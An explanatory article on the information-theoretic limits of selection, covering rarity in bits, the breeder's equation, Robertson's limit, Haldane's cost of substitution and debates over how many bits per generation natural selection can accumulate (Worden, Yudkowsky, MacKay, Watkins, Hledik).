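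The rarity of an outcome can differ from log2(1/p), which is a property of the selection procedure. Suppose a cutoff keeps the best tenth of the candidates and no two scores tie. Every survivor has a rarity of at least 3.32 bits, and the average is 4.76 bits. This does not violate the bound, because candidates have some rarity even without selection. A random draw from the base distribution averages 1.44 bits, and about one draw in a thousand has 10 bits or more.

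However, a filter has to be correspondingly strict to produce rare outcomes reliably. Yudkowsky remarks that one would have to try far more than a trillion random arrangements of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Selecting from a trillion candidates gains at most 39.9 bits. Writers can produce arrangements much rarer than one in a trillion because they compose the text instead of filtering random arrangements.

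The rarity of an outcome also depends on the set of possibilities. A grammatical sentence is extremely rare among random strings of letters but common among a language model's outputs. Functional information and optimization power, like bits of shift, are therefore meaningful only relative to a stated base distribution.

Rarity measures depend on how outcomes rank, but not on how much better one is than another. In the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant imagines a problem in which solutions score between 0 and 1 and half score at least 0.99. One bit of optimization power is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that weights each outcome by how far its value exceeds that of the worst one. But expanding the list of possibilities to include a terrible outcome that never occurs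 can then make the measured optimization power arbitrarily small.

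## Selective breeding: selection intensity, heritability and the bits that reach the offspring

Many traits that breeders work with, such as body weight, roughly follow a normal distribution. For these traits, the log2(1/p) bound limits the gain per generation, and breeders can calculate how much of the shift in the parents reaches their offspring.

### Selection intensity and the breeder's equation

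Suppose a breeder weighs a flock of chickens and keeps every bird above a cutoff. The selection intensity, i, is how far the mean of the selected birds lies above the mean of the flock, in standard deviations. Iowa State University's *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter, sets up the calculation with the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. At a distance of x standard deviations from the mean, this height is z(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). If the cutoff is at c, the mean of the selected birds is

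i = (1/p) · ∫ x · z(x) dx, integrated from c upwards.

The slope of the curve at x is −x · z(x), so the integral equals the curve's total drop from c to infinity, which is z(c). Therefore

i = z(c)/p.

To keep the best tenth, the breeder sets the cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The height of the normal curve there is 0.1755, and dividing by 0.1 gives a selection intensity i of 1.755. No other way of choosing a tenth of the flock gives a higher mean, because it would replace some birds above the cutoff with birds below it.

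The offspring do not inherit all of this advantage. A bird's weight depends on its genes but also on feed, health and luck. Its breeding value is the sum of the average effects of its genes on the trait, and it passes on half of this value, on average, to each chick. Heritability, h², is the share of the variance in a trait that is due to differences in breeding value. If trait and breeding value are jointly normal, a bird that is one gram above the flock's mean has a breeding value that is h² grams above the mean, on average. With σ as the trait's standard deviation, the selected parents' advantage is i·σ, and the expected gain in the next generation is

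R = i · h² · σ.

In a flock with a mean weight of 800 g and a standard deviation of 100 g, the heaviest tenth average 976 g. If the heritability is 0.25, the breeder's equation predicts that their chicks will grow to an average of 844 g.

Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives typical heritabilities of 50% or more for adult size and body shape, and much lower ones for traits such as fertility. He notes that the straight-line relation between parents and offspring is an assumption, and that detailed studies sometimes find departures from it.

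Lecture notes from the University of New England give a more general form of the equation, R = i · r · σ_A. Here σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values, and r, the accuracy, is the correlation between breeding values and the measure the breeder uses to rank candidates. When a breeder ranks birds by their own weight, r is the square root of heritability, and the two forms agree. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour* (2026) applies the equation to selecting the tenth of laying hens with the lowest genetic tendency to crowd together in piles.

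### How much of the bound goes into the mean

Moving a bell curve up by i standard deviations without changing its shape gives a KL divergence of i²/2 nats. Truncation selection moves the mean by the same amount but also cuts off the lower part of the curve, so its divergence is larger.

The calculation starts from the ratio between the moved curve and the original one, whose natural logarithm at x is i·x − i²/2. The selected birds have a mean of i, so averaging this logarithm over them gives i² − i²/2 = i²/2. The rest of their divergence from the original curve is their divergence from the moved curve. For a clean cutoff the total is ln(1/p) nats, so

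ln(1/p) = i²/2 + (divergence of the selected birds from the moved curve).

The last term combines the bits from the narrowing of the distribution with the bits from its shape, which has a sharp edge at the cutoff. Barton (2017), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, uses the formula for the divergence between two bell curves, which separates a change in the mean from a change in variance. Applying this formula to the selected birds gives the number of bits from the narrowing, and the remaining bits come from the shape.

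| Selected fraction p | Selection intensity i | Bound | Shift in the mean | Narrowing | Change of shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.798 | 1.00 bit | 0.46 bits (46%) | 0.27 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 1/10 | 1.755 | 3.32 bits | 2.22 bits (67%) | 0.68 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 1/100 | 2.665 | 6.64 bits | 5.12 bits (77%) | 1.03 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 1/1000 | 3.367 | 9.97 bits | 8.18 bits (82%) | 1.27 bits | 0.52 bits |

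Mating restores much of the variation that selection removes. Barton describes the infinitesimal model, the standard approximation for traits that depend on very many genes of small effect. In this model, the breeding values of two parents' offspring follow a bell curve around the parents' average, and the width of the curve does not depend on the parents' own breeding values. If the parents are unrelated, the variance among their offspring is half the variance of breeding values in the original population.

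Suppose a trait is fully heritable and the breeder keeps the best tenth. The variance among the selected parents is 17% of the original. Among their offspring it recovers to 58%, of which 50 percentage points come from the reshuffling of genes within families. The reduced variance then contributes 0.09 bits in the offspring, compared with 0.68 in the parents, while the shift in the mean still contributes 2.22 bits.

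### The square-root ceiling

Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the equation above implies that i²/2 is at most ln(1/p), or

i ≤ √(2 · ln(1/p)).

Selection intensity is at most 1.18 times the square root of log2(1/p), the bound in bits. This ceiling is 1.18, 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72 for the four selected fractions in the table, and truncation selection gets closer to it as p shrinks. The ceiling holds for any filter on a normally distributed trait, but not for traits with a few extreme values, where keeping the single best candidate can raise the mean by many standard deviations.

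The ceiling on progress grows with the square root of the number of bits, so doubling it takes four times as many bits. A breeder who keeps one bird in 10,000 instead of one in ten needs a thousand times as many candidates for each parent. The bound rises fourfold, from 3.32 to 13.29 bits, but the selection intensity rises only from 1.755 to 3.96.

Simulated breeding programmes also show diminishing returns. In *Optimizing progeny size and number of crosses under genomic selection* (2026), raising the number of offspring per cross from 25 to 200 increased the genetic gain over 50 years by 63% when genes did not interact, and by 57% to 65% when they did.

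### The heritability discount

The data processing inequality implies that selection cannot shift breeding values by more bits than it shifts the trait. A "strong" data processing inequality gives a tighter bound by limiting the share of the divergence that can pass from the trait to breeding values. In *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013) define this share as the largest possible ratio of divergence after processing to divergence before it.

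Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, prove that for a normally distributed signal with independent normal noise, the largest share is the signal's variance divided by the total variance. This is the squared correlation between the signal and the noisy result, and it is the same in both directions. The squared correlation between a trait and its breeding value is h². If the two are jointly normal and the breeder selects on the trait alone, the shift in a selected parent's breeding value is therefore at most

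h² · log2(1/p) bits.

For p = 1/10 and h² = 0.25, at most 0.83 of the bound's 3.32 bits can reach the breeding value. At least 0.56 bits do, because selection raises the mean breeding value by i·h, or 0.88 of its standard deviations, and this shift alone accounts for that many. Selection also slightly narrows the distribution of breeding values, which brings the total to 0.57 bits for a selected parent. Mating undoes most of the narrowing, which leaves 0.56 bits in the offspring's breeding values.

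The shift in the offspring's own weights is even smaller, 0.14 bits, because feed, health and luck add new variation. In the flock of 800 g birds, this shift is the rise from 800 to 844 g. Errors in the score used to rank a language model's outputs cause a similar loss.

The discount of exactly h² depends on joint normality. Anantharam and colleagues disproved an earlier claim by Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover that a squared correlation always gives the right share. In the counterexample, a fair coin toss passes through a channel that sometimes erases the result. The squared correlation is 0.60, even with the most favourable numerical coding of the outcomes, but up to 63% of the information can get through. So h² is not a guaranteed limit for a trait that depends on one or two genes of large effect.

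Breeders can reduce the loss by ranking candidates on something more closely correlated with breeding value than the animal's own trait. That correlation is called the accuracy, r, and in the general form of the breeder's equation the share of the bits that can reach the offspring is r². Hill reports a test on American dairy bulls, which must be ranked without milk records of their own. Predictions from ancestors' records had an accuracy of 0.32. Adding data from thousands of DNA markers raised it to between 0.56 and 0.58.

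At a given selected fraction, the gain in milk yield is proportional to accuracy, so both nearly double. The limit on bits is proportional to the square of accuracy, so it more than triples. If breeders keep a tenth of the bulls, the limit rises from 0.34 bits to between 1.04 and 1.12 bits.

### One generation of maize

In 1896, plant breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for high and low oil content. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives the figures for one early generation of the high-oil line. The mean oil content in 1897 was 4.78%. The breeders chose 24 plants with a mean of 5.2%, and the offspring averaged 5.1%. The parents were 0.42 percentage points above the 1897 mean and the offspring were 0.32 points above it, so the realized heritability, which is the offspring's gain divided by the parents' advantage, was 0.76. A figure from a single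 generation is uncertain, partly because the two crops grew in different seasons.

The number of bits also depends on how many plants the breeders tested:

| Plants tested | Selected fraction p | Bound | Bits reaching the breeding value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1/4 | 2.00 bits | 0.89 to 1.52 |
| 240 | 1/10 | 3.32 bits | 1.69 to 2.53 |

The fraction selected, p, was probably closer to 1/4 than to 1/10. An advantage of 0.42 points implies a standard deviation of 0.33 points if p was 1/4, and 0.24 if it was 1/10. The larger standard deviation fits better with the starting population, whose oil content ranged from 4 to 6% according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

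### Different selected fractions for sires and dams

One male can father many offspring, so breeders usually select males (sires) more strictly than females (dams). Since each parent contributes half of an offspring's genes, the effective selection intensity is the average of the two sexes' intensities. The number of bits that reach the offspring's breeding value is at most h² times the average of the two sexes' bounds.

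Researchers at Virginia Tech have bred one line of chickens for high body weight at eight weeks and another for low weight since 1957. In the first four generations, they selected 8 sires and 48 dams per line from about 150 to 250 birds, according to *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*. For a flock of 200 with equal numbers of males and females, the figures are:

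| | Selected fraction | Bound | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sires | 8% | 3.64 bits | 1.86 |
| Dams | 48% | 1.06 bits | 0.83 |
| Average of the two sexes | – | 2.35 bits | 1.34 |
| Same fraction of both sexes | 28% | 1.84 bits | 1.20 |

The last row also has 56 parents out of 200 birds. Stricter selection of sires gives more progress from the same number of parents because the 8 sires contribute as many genes to the next generation as the 48 dams.

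*Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight in chickens divergently selected* (2025) gives average realized heritabilities of 0.30 for males and 0.27 for females over those four generations. With a heritability of 0.3, the offspring's breeding values shift by between 0.39 and 0.71 bits per generation.

Dairy breeders divide the calculation further, into the sires and dams of future bulls and the sires and dams of future cows. Notes from the University of New England give the yearly gain as the sum of the four groups' genetic advantages divided by the sum of their generation lengths. Waiting for a bull's daughters to produce milk makes the estimate of his breeding value more accurate but lengthens the generation.

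### Gains over many generations

The Illinois breeders continued selecting for more than a century. By 2004, the oil content of the high line had risen from 4.7% to 22.1%, far outside the starting range and a gain of about 54 times the response in the 1897 generation. The low line came close to 0% oil and could go no further, but it still contained useful genetic variation. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that oil content rose again quickly when breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations.

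Hill describes a later cross between the high and low lines, which showed why progress lasted so long. About 50 regions of the genome contributed to a difference of 17 percentage points, and none contributed more than about 0.3 points.

Over many generations of sexual reproduction, the total shift can exceed the sum of the bounds for each round. Suppose a breeder with a very large flock keeps the best tenth for ten generations, starting from a heritability of 0.25. Under the infinitesimal model, the mean breeding value rises by 0.88 standard deviations in the first generation. The gain then levels off at about 0.76 per generation because selection slightly narrows the distribution (the Bulmer effect). After ten generations, the mean has risen by 7.7 of the original standard deviations, a shift of 43 bits, while the ten bounds add up to 33.2 bits.

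This is possible because each chick in the tenth generation descends from two selected parents, four selected grandparents and so on, and recombination brings together favourable genes from all of them. If the animals were cloned and had no new mutations, each would have only one ancestor per generation, and the limit would be 33.2 bits.

Barton's simulations show that moderate selection can produce such large shifts even in a small population. In a population of 100 individuals with 3,000 genes, it raised the trait mean by about 11 genetic standard deviations in 100 generations. The variance due to additive gene effects was only 25% lower than in a population without selection.

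### Robertson's limit

In a small population, chance eventually uses up the genetic variation on which selection depends. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealized population that would lose variation at the same rate. Each generation, chance removes a share 1/(2Ne) of the additive genetic variance, and the response to selection falls in proportion. Adding up this shrinking series gives a total of

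1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + … = 2Ne.

The total response is therefore limited to 2Ne times the first generation's response, as the geneticist Alan Robertson derived in 1960. Some unfavourable gene variants spread to the whole population by chance, despite selection against them. Roberts explains in *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* that Robertson also showed that half of the total gain should come within 1.4 × Ne generations if genes act additively. For the Virginia chickens, *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* gives effective population sizes (Ne) of 32.1 for the high line and 38.3 for the low line, so the limits are about 64 and 77 times the first generation's response.

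Robertson's limit means that harder selection now can reduce the eventual total response. If a breeder tests T animals per generation and keeps a fraction p, there are p·T parents. Treating this number as Ne gives a total response of 2·p·T·i·h²·σ. Since p·i equals z(c), the height of the normal curve at the cutoff, the total is greatest when the cutoff is at the curve's peak. This means keeping half the animals, which is only 1 bit of selection per generation.

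With 200 animals tested per generation and a heritability of 0.25, the formula gives:

| Selected fraction p | Parents | Bound per generation | First gain | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 1.00 bit | 0.20σ | 39.9σ |
| 1/10 | 20 | 3.32 bits | 0.44σ | 17.5σ |
| 1/100 | 2 | 6.64 bits | 0.67σ | 2.7σ |

Keeping the best tenth outperforms keeping the best half for just over 100 generations, so the best selected fraction depends on how long the programme runs. Robertson worked out this relationship in 1970, and Frankham (1977), in *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*, tested it with data from fruit flies. He and his colleagues had selected for more abdominal bristles over 50 generations, using several population sizes and selected fractions.

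When the researchers tested 100 flies per generation, keeping 20% was ahead after 12 generations, but keeping 40% had overtaken it by generation 25 and was still ahead at generation 50. When they tested 200 flies, keeping 10% gave more progress than keeping 20% or 40% at every comparison. The predicted rankings were nearly all correct for short programmes with many flies but poor for longer programmes with fewer flies, where keeping 40% did better than expected and keeping 20% did worse.

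Frankham favours the explanation that stricter selection pushes the effective population size (Ne) further below the number of parents. In theory, Ne is about 79% of the number of parents when breeders keep 40% of the candidates, but only 45% when they keep 10%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the lines with 10% selection would then have suffered most, and they did not. Results also varied widely among lines under the same treatment, so chance may have played a part.

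Other experiments support Robertson's theory more strongly. Barton cites a review by Kenneth Weber and Leonard Diggins of laboratory selection over 50 generations, in which the responses were remarkably close to the prediction. Over longer periods, new mutations add variation that the limit does not include, so a population that is not too small can keep responding to selection indefinitely.

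## Natural selection: from reproductive excess to bits per generation

Breeders choose how many animals to keep, but in nature a population of constant size can lose only its surplus offspring, so a species' fertility limits how strictly selection can act. The claim that evolution gains at most a few bits per generation grew out of this limit. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with another, Motoo Kimura converted such deaths into bits in 1961, and Robert Worden extended the limit to a whole species in 1995. The arithmetic is right for a single variant, but it does not apply to many variants in a sexual species.

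### Haldane's cost of substitution

Suppose a favourable gene variant has frequency q, and organisms without it are less likely to survive by a small fraction s. In each generation, selection then causes extra deaths equal to a share s(1−q) of the population, and the variant's frequency rises by about s·q·(1−q). Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/q, so s cancels out. Stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but for fewer generations. Adding up the deaths while the variant spreads from an initial frequency q₀ to the whole population gives

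total selective deaths / population size = ln(1/q₀).

For a variant that starts in one organism in a million, the total is 13.8 times the population. This formula applies to organisms with one copy of each gene. The total is usually higher in species with two copies, and Haldane settled on 30 times the population as a typical value. If selection can remove a tenth of the population each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. Nunney describes this as Haldane's limit on the long-term rate of evolution.

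These deaths need not shrink the population. Kimura and Crow (1969) write in *Natural selection and gene substitution* that a better gene can replace a worse one with little effect on population size, which they call a fundamental property of natural selection.

The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein derived a cost compatible with Haldane's but attributed it to environmental change, which makes a previously successful variant harmful. In his account, a favourable mutation in an unchanged environment imposes no cost. An environment that changes too quickly drives the species extinct rather than slowing substitution. On this view, Haldane's figure limits how much environmental change a species can survive.

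### From deaths to bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura measured genetic information by improbability. If a variant starts at frequency q₀, a randomly chosen genome carries it with probability q₀. Once every organism has it, selection has added log2(1/q₀) bits. Haldane's cost is the same quantity in natural units, ln(1/q₀), so each bit requires selective deaths equal to ln 2, or 0.693, times the population size.

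Kimura used a load of 0.199 per generation, which he derived from a theory that evolution minimizes the total genetic load. Dividing by 0.693 gives 0.29 bits per generation, the same as the ceiling for a filter that keeps 82% of the candidates. Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At one generation per year, 0.29 bits per generation gives 1.4 × 10⁸ bits.

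Worden's limit depends on the number of offspring, N, of an average mating pair. Two of them must survive to replace the parents, so the selected fraction is 2/N and the limit is log2(N/2) bits per generation. For sixteen offspring, this gives the 3 bits in Yudkowsky's example, and for four it gives 1 bit.

Worden's limit applies to "genetic information in the phenotype", which measures how tightly a species' traits cluster. Worden (2022) gives examples in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the original paper. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed, or if its body weights narrow from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg.

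Worden's measure differs from bits of shift. If the mean weight rises from 50 to 60 kg and the standard deviation stays at 10 kg, the KL divergence is 0.72 bits, but Worden's measure stays the same because the clustering has not changed.

### Why sixteen offspring rarely give 3 bits

Many deaths have nothing to do with genes. If accidents kill twelve of sixteen offspring at random and selection picks the best two of the remaining four, the genetic shift is at most 1 bit. For this reason, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, puts the selection pressure on mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, although many mammals have more than four young.

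Survival in nature also rises gradually with the quality of an organism, without a sharp cutoff. James Crow and Kimura compared the two kinds of selection in 1979. They found that selection became less efficient, but not greatly so, when fitness rose gradually over one or two standard deviations of a trait. A calculation for a normally distributed trait gives a similar result. Suppose half the population survives, and the chance of survival rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across a range centred on the mean:

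| Range over which survival rises from 0 to 1 | Selection intensity | Shift in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cutoff | 0.80 | 1.00 bit |
| One standard deviation | 0.77 | 0.72 bits |
| Two standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.48 bits |

With the widest range, more than half of the bits are lost, but the selection intensity falls by only 14%. Most of the lost bits come from the distribution's narrowing and sharp edge, which mating largely undoes. Gradual survival therefore gains far fewer bits than a cutoff, but improves the next generation only slightly less.

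An exact cutoff also produces a given variance in relative fitness with the smallest genetic load. *On the relationship between the load and the variance of relative fitness* (Shnol, Ermakova and Kondrashov, 2011) proves that a variance V requires a load of at least V/(1+V). The load reaches this minimum when some types have zero fitness and all the others are equally fit. For V = 1, the minimum load is 1/2, which corresponds to a filter that keeps half the population.

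Finally, selection has to remove harmful new mutations. Biologists summarize the deaths this takes as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier at once causes one death, and a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 also causes one on average, because it spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. When selection only balances new mutations, mutation reverses the shift that selection makes in the distribution each generation, so the species gains nothing over time.

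### Yudkowsky's bound on the genome

Yudkowsky used the rule of one mutation, one death to estimate how much of the human genome can be meaningful. Mammals copy about one DNA position in 100 million incorrectly per generation. If one bit of selection can remove about one mutation per genome in each generation, it can protect about 100 million of the genome's roughly 3 billion positions. At two bits per position, this is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

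Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. The population maintained more information than his calculation allowed. Wei Dai, a participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the maintainable information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the information. Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would only double. Yudkowsky added a note that his 25-megabyte calculation should be considered a failure, but he still thought that an average of about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

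A LessWrong summary of the discussion identifies the error. Even if each mutation causes one death, each death can remove several mutations, because organisms with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die.

At the mutation rate above, copying the 3 billion positions of the human genome introduces about 30 mutations. Suppose all of them are harmful and genomes carry M harmful mutations on average. With random mating, the number varies between organisms with a standard deviation of about √M. Eliminating the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8·√M. This offsets the 30 new mutations when M is about 1,400, or one position in two million. So under perfect selection, a mammal could maintain a genome in which every position mattered.

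The 25-megabyte limit does not follow from 1 bit of selection per generation. That does not prove that the rest of the genome is meaningful, and selection in nature is far from perfect.

### Why recombination breaks the sum

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who wants to send a message to her colleague Bob. She breeds wild fruit flies in her cell for many generations and encodes the message by choosing which flies reproduce. When she releases the last generation, Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The information that selection has put into the genome is what Bob can learn from it about Alice's selection criterion.

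Bob may catch only one fly because Alice could otherwise spread her message across the population in one generation, putting a tiny part in each fly. A species' design has to be present in every member. Watkins's quantity therefore excludes the bits of choice, up to one per organism, that Goetz counted.

In Watkins's model, a genome has L positions, each holding either a good or a bad letter. At the start, both letters are equally common at every position. The fitter half of the population reproduces, and each offspring draws its letter at every position independently from the whole pool of survivors. This mixes genes more thoroughly than real mating, in which an offspring has two parents and neighbouring genes tend to stay together.

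The number of good letters per genome follows a bell curve. As in selective breeding, keeping the better half raises the mean by √(2/π), or 0.798, standard deviations. With many positions, the frequency at each one hardly changes, so the offspring vary almost as much as their parents' generation did. The next round therefore raises the mean by another 0.798 standard deviations. After t generations, the curve has moved by t·√(2/π) standard deviations. The KL divergence is half the square of this distance in nats, so in bits it is

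(t²/π) / ln 2 ≈ 0.46·t².

The first generation adds 0.46 bits. The second adds 1.38 bits, more than the log2(1/p) of 1 bit, and brings the total to 1.84. A population of clones without new mutations, filtered in the same way, gains exactly 1 bit per generation while enough different genotypes remain.

| Generations | Clones, total bits | Complete reshuffling, total bits | Added in the last generation by reshuffling |
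|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.13 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.5 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 45.9 | 8.73 |

The single-round proof still holds, because the parents chosen in the second round are exactly 1 bit from the population they were chosen from. The proof does not limit the 1.38-bit gain, which is the difference between two distances from the original population. That difference can exceed 1 bit because moving a bell curve twice as far takes four times as many bits.

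For clones, the cap on ratios limits the total to t bits. Reshuffling removes this cap because it creates combinations that no survivor carried. With 10,000 positions, one round of selection and reshuffling makes the genome with only good letters about 3 × 10³⁴ times as likely, although it is still far too rare to occur. Reshuffling initially loses 0.54 bits because it breaks up favourable combinations the filter selected, but it allows far larger gains in later rounds.

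Yudkowsky's phrase "1 bit per gene pool per generation" is therefore correct for the shift of one survivor in one round when half the population survives, but wrong as a limit on what a sexual species can accumulate. He argued that gene variants compete for the single bit, because an organism with a variant that adds 50% to fitness will often outreproduce one with a variant that adds 1%. But recombination can put both variants in the same organism, and they can then spread together.

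Watkins also calculated how much information such a population can maintain against mutation. If u is the chance of an error at each position, the limit is about 0.11/u² bits for very long genomes with complete reshuffling. Asexual organisms can maintain only on the order of log(N)/u bits, where N is the population size. To approach the 0.11/u² limit, a sexual population needs more than about 1/(4u) members, which is 25 million at the mammalian mutation rate.

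### MacKay's result and Worden's reply

The physicist David MacKay had challenged Worden's limit in 1999, eight years before Yudkowsky's essay. In MacKay's model, an organism's fitness is the number of good letters among the G positions in its genome. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination.

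MacKay's bits are good letters. If a genome has a million positions and half of the letters are good, the standard deviation is 500 letters, and one round of selection adds about 399 good letters to the average genome. The same generation counts very differently under the other definitions:

| Quantity | Gain in one generation |
|---|---|
| MacKay: good letters in an average genome | 399 |
| Watkins: information about the criterion in one genome | 0.46 bits |
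| Worden: tighter clustering of the trait "number of good letters" | almost 0 bits |

The disagreement goes beyond definitions, because MacKay's conclusion that sexual species can gain far more than one bit per generation holds in his model under all three approaches. In a large enough population with complete reshuffling, selection would make every letter good in about 2,000 generations. By Watkins's measure, this is a million bits, or about 500 per generation on average. The whole population would then share a single genotype, so a measure of clustering applied to every position would also give a million bits.

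In a 2022 reply, Worden argues that MacKay never defined the information that an organism's traits express, and that the model's assumption of additive fitness is absurd. A protein's function depends on how it folds, and folding is not a sum of separate contributions from DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so fitness is at the very least a product of different genes' contributions.

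The limit does not hold merely because fitness effects multiply. If each good letter multiplies fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good letters are still the fittest, and a cutoff keeps exactly the same half of the population as it would if the effects added. The difficulty arises when a change helps only in combination with certain others, because recombination then breaks up good combinations as well as assembling them. Worden is right that complex organs must involve many such dependencies. But MacKay assumed only that many small changes have roughly additive effects near the current genome, and the many small genetic contributions to oil content in the Illinois maize fit this assumption.

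Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one organism in sixteen has the right traits by chance. These traits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so ten stages take 1,300 generations, and the rate is 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed up the spread.

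If the ten improvements are useful separately, recombination lets them all spread at the same time, and the whole process takes about 130 generations. If each improvement is useful only after the previous one is in place, it takes Worden's 1,300 generations. The argument therefore depends on how many improvements are available at once and how much they depend on one another.

Worden acknowledges that the 1995 derivation was not mathematically rigorous, particularly for sexual reproduction. In the postscript, Worden still uses the limit to argue that human brains can contain at most a few percent more design information than those of other primates, a conclusion that would need other evidence without the limit.

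### How fast a whole population can gain information

Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit that holds with or without recombination. Evolution is partly random, so it gives a distribution over possible sets of genotype frequencies, and selection changes that distribution. The population-level information is the KL divergence between the distributions with and without selection. It is at least as large as the information in a single genotype drawn from the population.

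Their theorem states that in one generation

gain in population-level information ≤ k · N · C.

Here N is the population size, and C is the cost of selection defined earlier, the KL divergence of one parent's genotype from that of a random member of the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each offspring.

The proof treats each new generation as a set of random draws. Producing N offspring takes kN draws of a parent, and selection shifts each draw by C bits. Given the current frequencies, the draws are independent, so their shifts add up to kN·C bits. Recombination and mutation then turn the chosen parents into offspring. By the data processing inequality, this step cannot increase the divergence, so one generation adds at most kN·C bits of information.

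The single-round bound limits C to log2(1/p), so C is at most 1 bit when half the candidates reproduce. In a sexual population of 1,000, the population-level limit is then 2,000 bits per generation, because the 1-bit bound applies to each draw and a population consists of many draws.

Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, also found a limit that grows with population size. Favourable mutations can spread simultaneously at fewer than (Ne/2)·ln(1/(1−L)) places in the genome, where Ne is the effective population size and L is the load available for such selection. With Ne = 10,000 and L = 0.1, the limit is about 527 places.

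### Weak selection gets more from the same cost

How close a population comes to the theorem's upper bound depends on the strength of selection. Without selection, a new favourable variant in one member of an asexual population of 100 would have a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone.

To make success certain, selection must allow only the one carrier to reproduce. The selected fraction is then 1/100, and the cost is log2(100), or 6.64 bits. Without selection, the outcome had a 1-in-100 chance, so the population also gains 6.64 bits. The theorem would allow 664 bits. The gain is smaller because selection makes all 100 draws of a parent pick the carrier, and 99 of those draws add nothing to the final outcome.

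Weak selection wastes much less. If a slight advantage raises the variant's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the information gained is only 0.0056 bits, but the total cost over all generations is about 0.000057 by the standard approximation for weak selection. This is about 98 bits per unit of cost, close to the maximum of N = 100. Small biases in many separate draws accumulate over the generations, and few of them are redundant.

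Hledík and colleagues use this result to explain the older limits. Kimura and Worden used models that left out chance, in which one unit of cost yields at most one bit. That limit is correct for very strong selection, but it can be too low by a factor of N for weak selection.

### Maintaining 88 bits with 1,000 weak genes

Selection also has to maintain information after accumulating it. Hledík and colleagues did not find a general limit for this, but they simulated a sexual population of 40 organisms with 1,000 loci, or positions in the genome. Each locus had a favourable variant, which raised fitness by 1%, and an unfavourable one. Mutation flipped each variant with a probability of 0.0005 per generation, and the loci recombined freely.

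Once selection and mutation balanced, the distribution of the number of favourable variants per organism differed by 88.0 bits from the distribution without selection. Each locus contributed only about 0.088 bits, equivalent to the favourable variant having an average frequency of about 67% instead of 50%. Although no single locus reliably carried its favourable variant, together the loci moved the trait far outside the range expected without selection.

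The average cost of selection was 0.0012 bits per generation, so the population maintained about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. At loci under very strong selection, a population can maintain about 0.69/μ bits per unit, where μ is the mutation rate. In this example, that would be about 1,400 bits, or one-fiftieth as much.

For strong selection, the figure of 0.69/μ is about 70 million bits at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and 1 bit of selection, counting one bit for each locus with two variants. This is close to the 100 million DNA positions in Yudkowsky's essay. His estimate is therefore roughly right for independent sites where selection removes each mutation as soon as it appears, but not for weakly selected sites.

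The efficiency of weak selection depends on recombination. When Hledík and colleagues simulated 10,000 loci without it, the population maintained less information at every cost of selection. Even with free recombination, efficiency fell once the cost reached about 0.1 bits per generation, as each variant's fate depended more on the other variants in the same genome.

In principle, the theorem allows humans to accumulate information very fast. With an effective population size of 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the genome's capacity. At one bit per unit of cost, the total would be only 30,000 bits. Hledík and colleagues consider it unlikely that human ancestors gained information at the higher rate, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed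 earlier adaptations.

### What counts as information made by selection

Peck and Waxman instead base their measure on the length of a code. Suppose someone has to describe an organism in zeros and ones. Without a theory, it makes sense to assign the codewords at random. Someone who knows the fitness of every type, and knows that selection favours fit types, would give the fittest types the shortest codewords. "Reproductive information" is the average number of digits this saves.

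If Q of the Ω possible types are at least as fit as a given organism, the organism's reproductive information is within 4 bits of log2(Ω/Q). When reproductive information is large, it is therefore almost the same as Szostak's functional information with fitness as the function.

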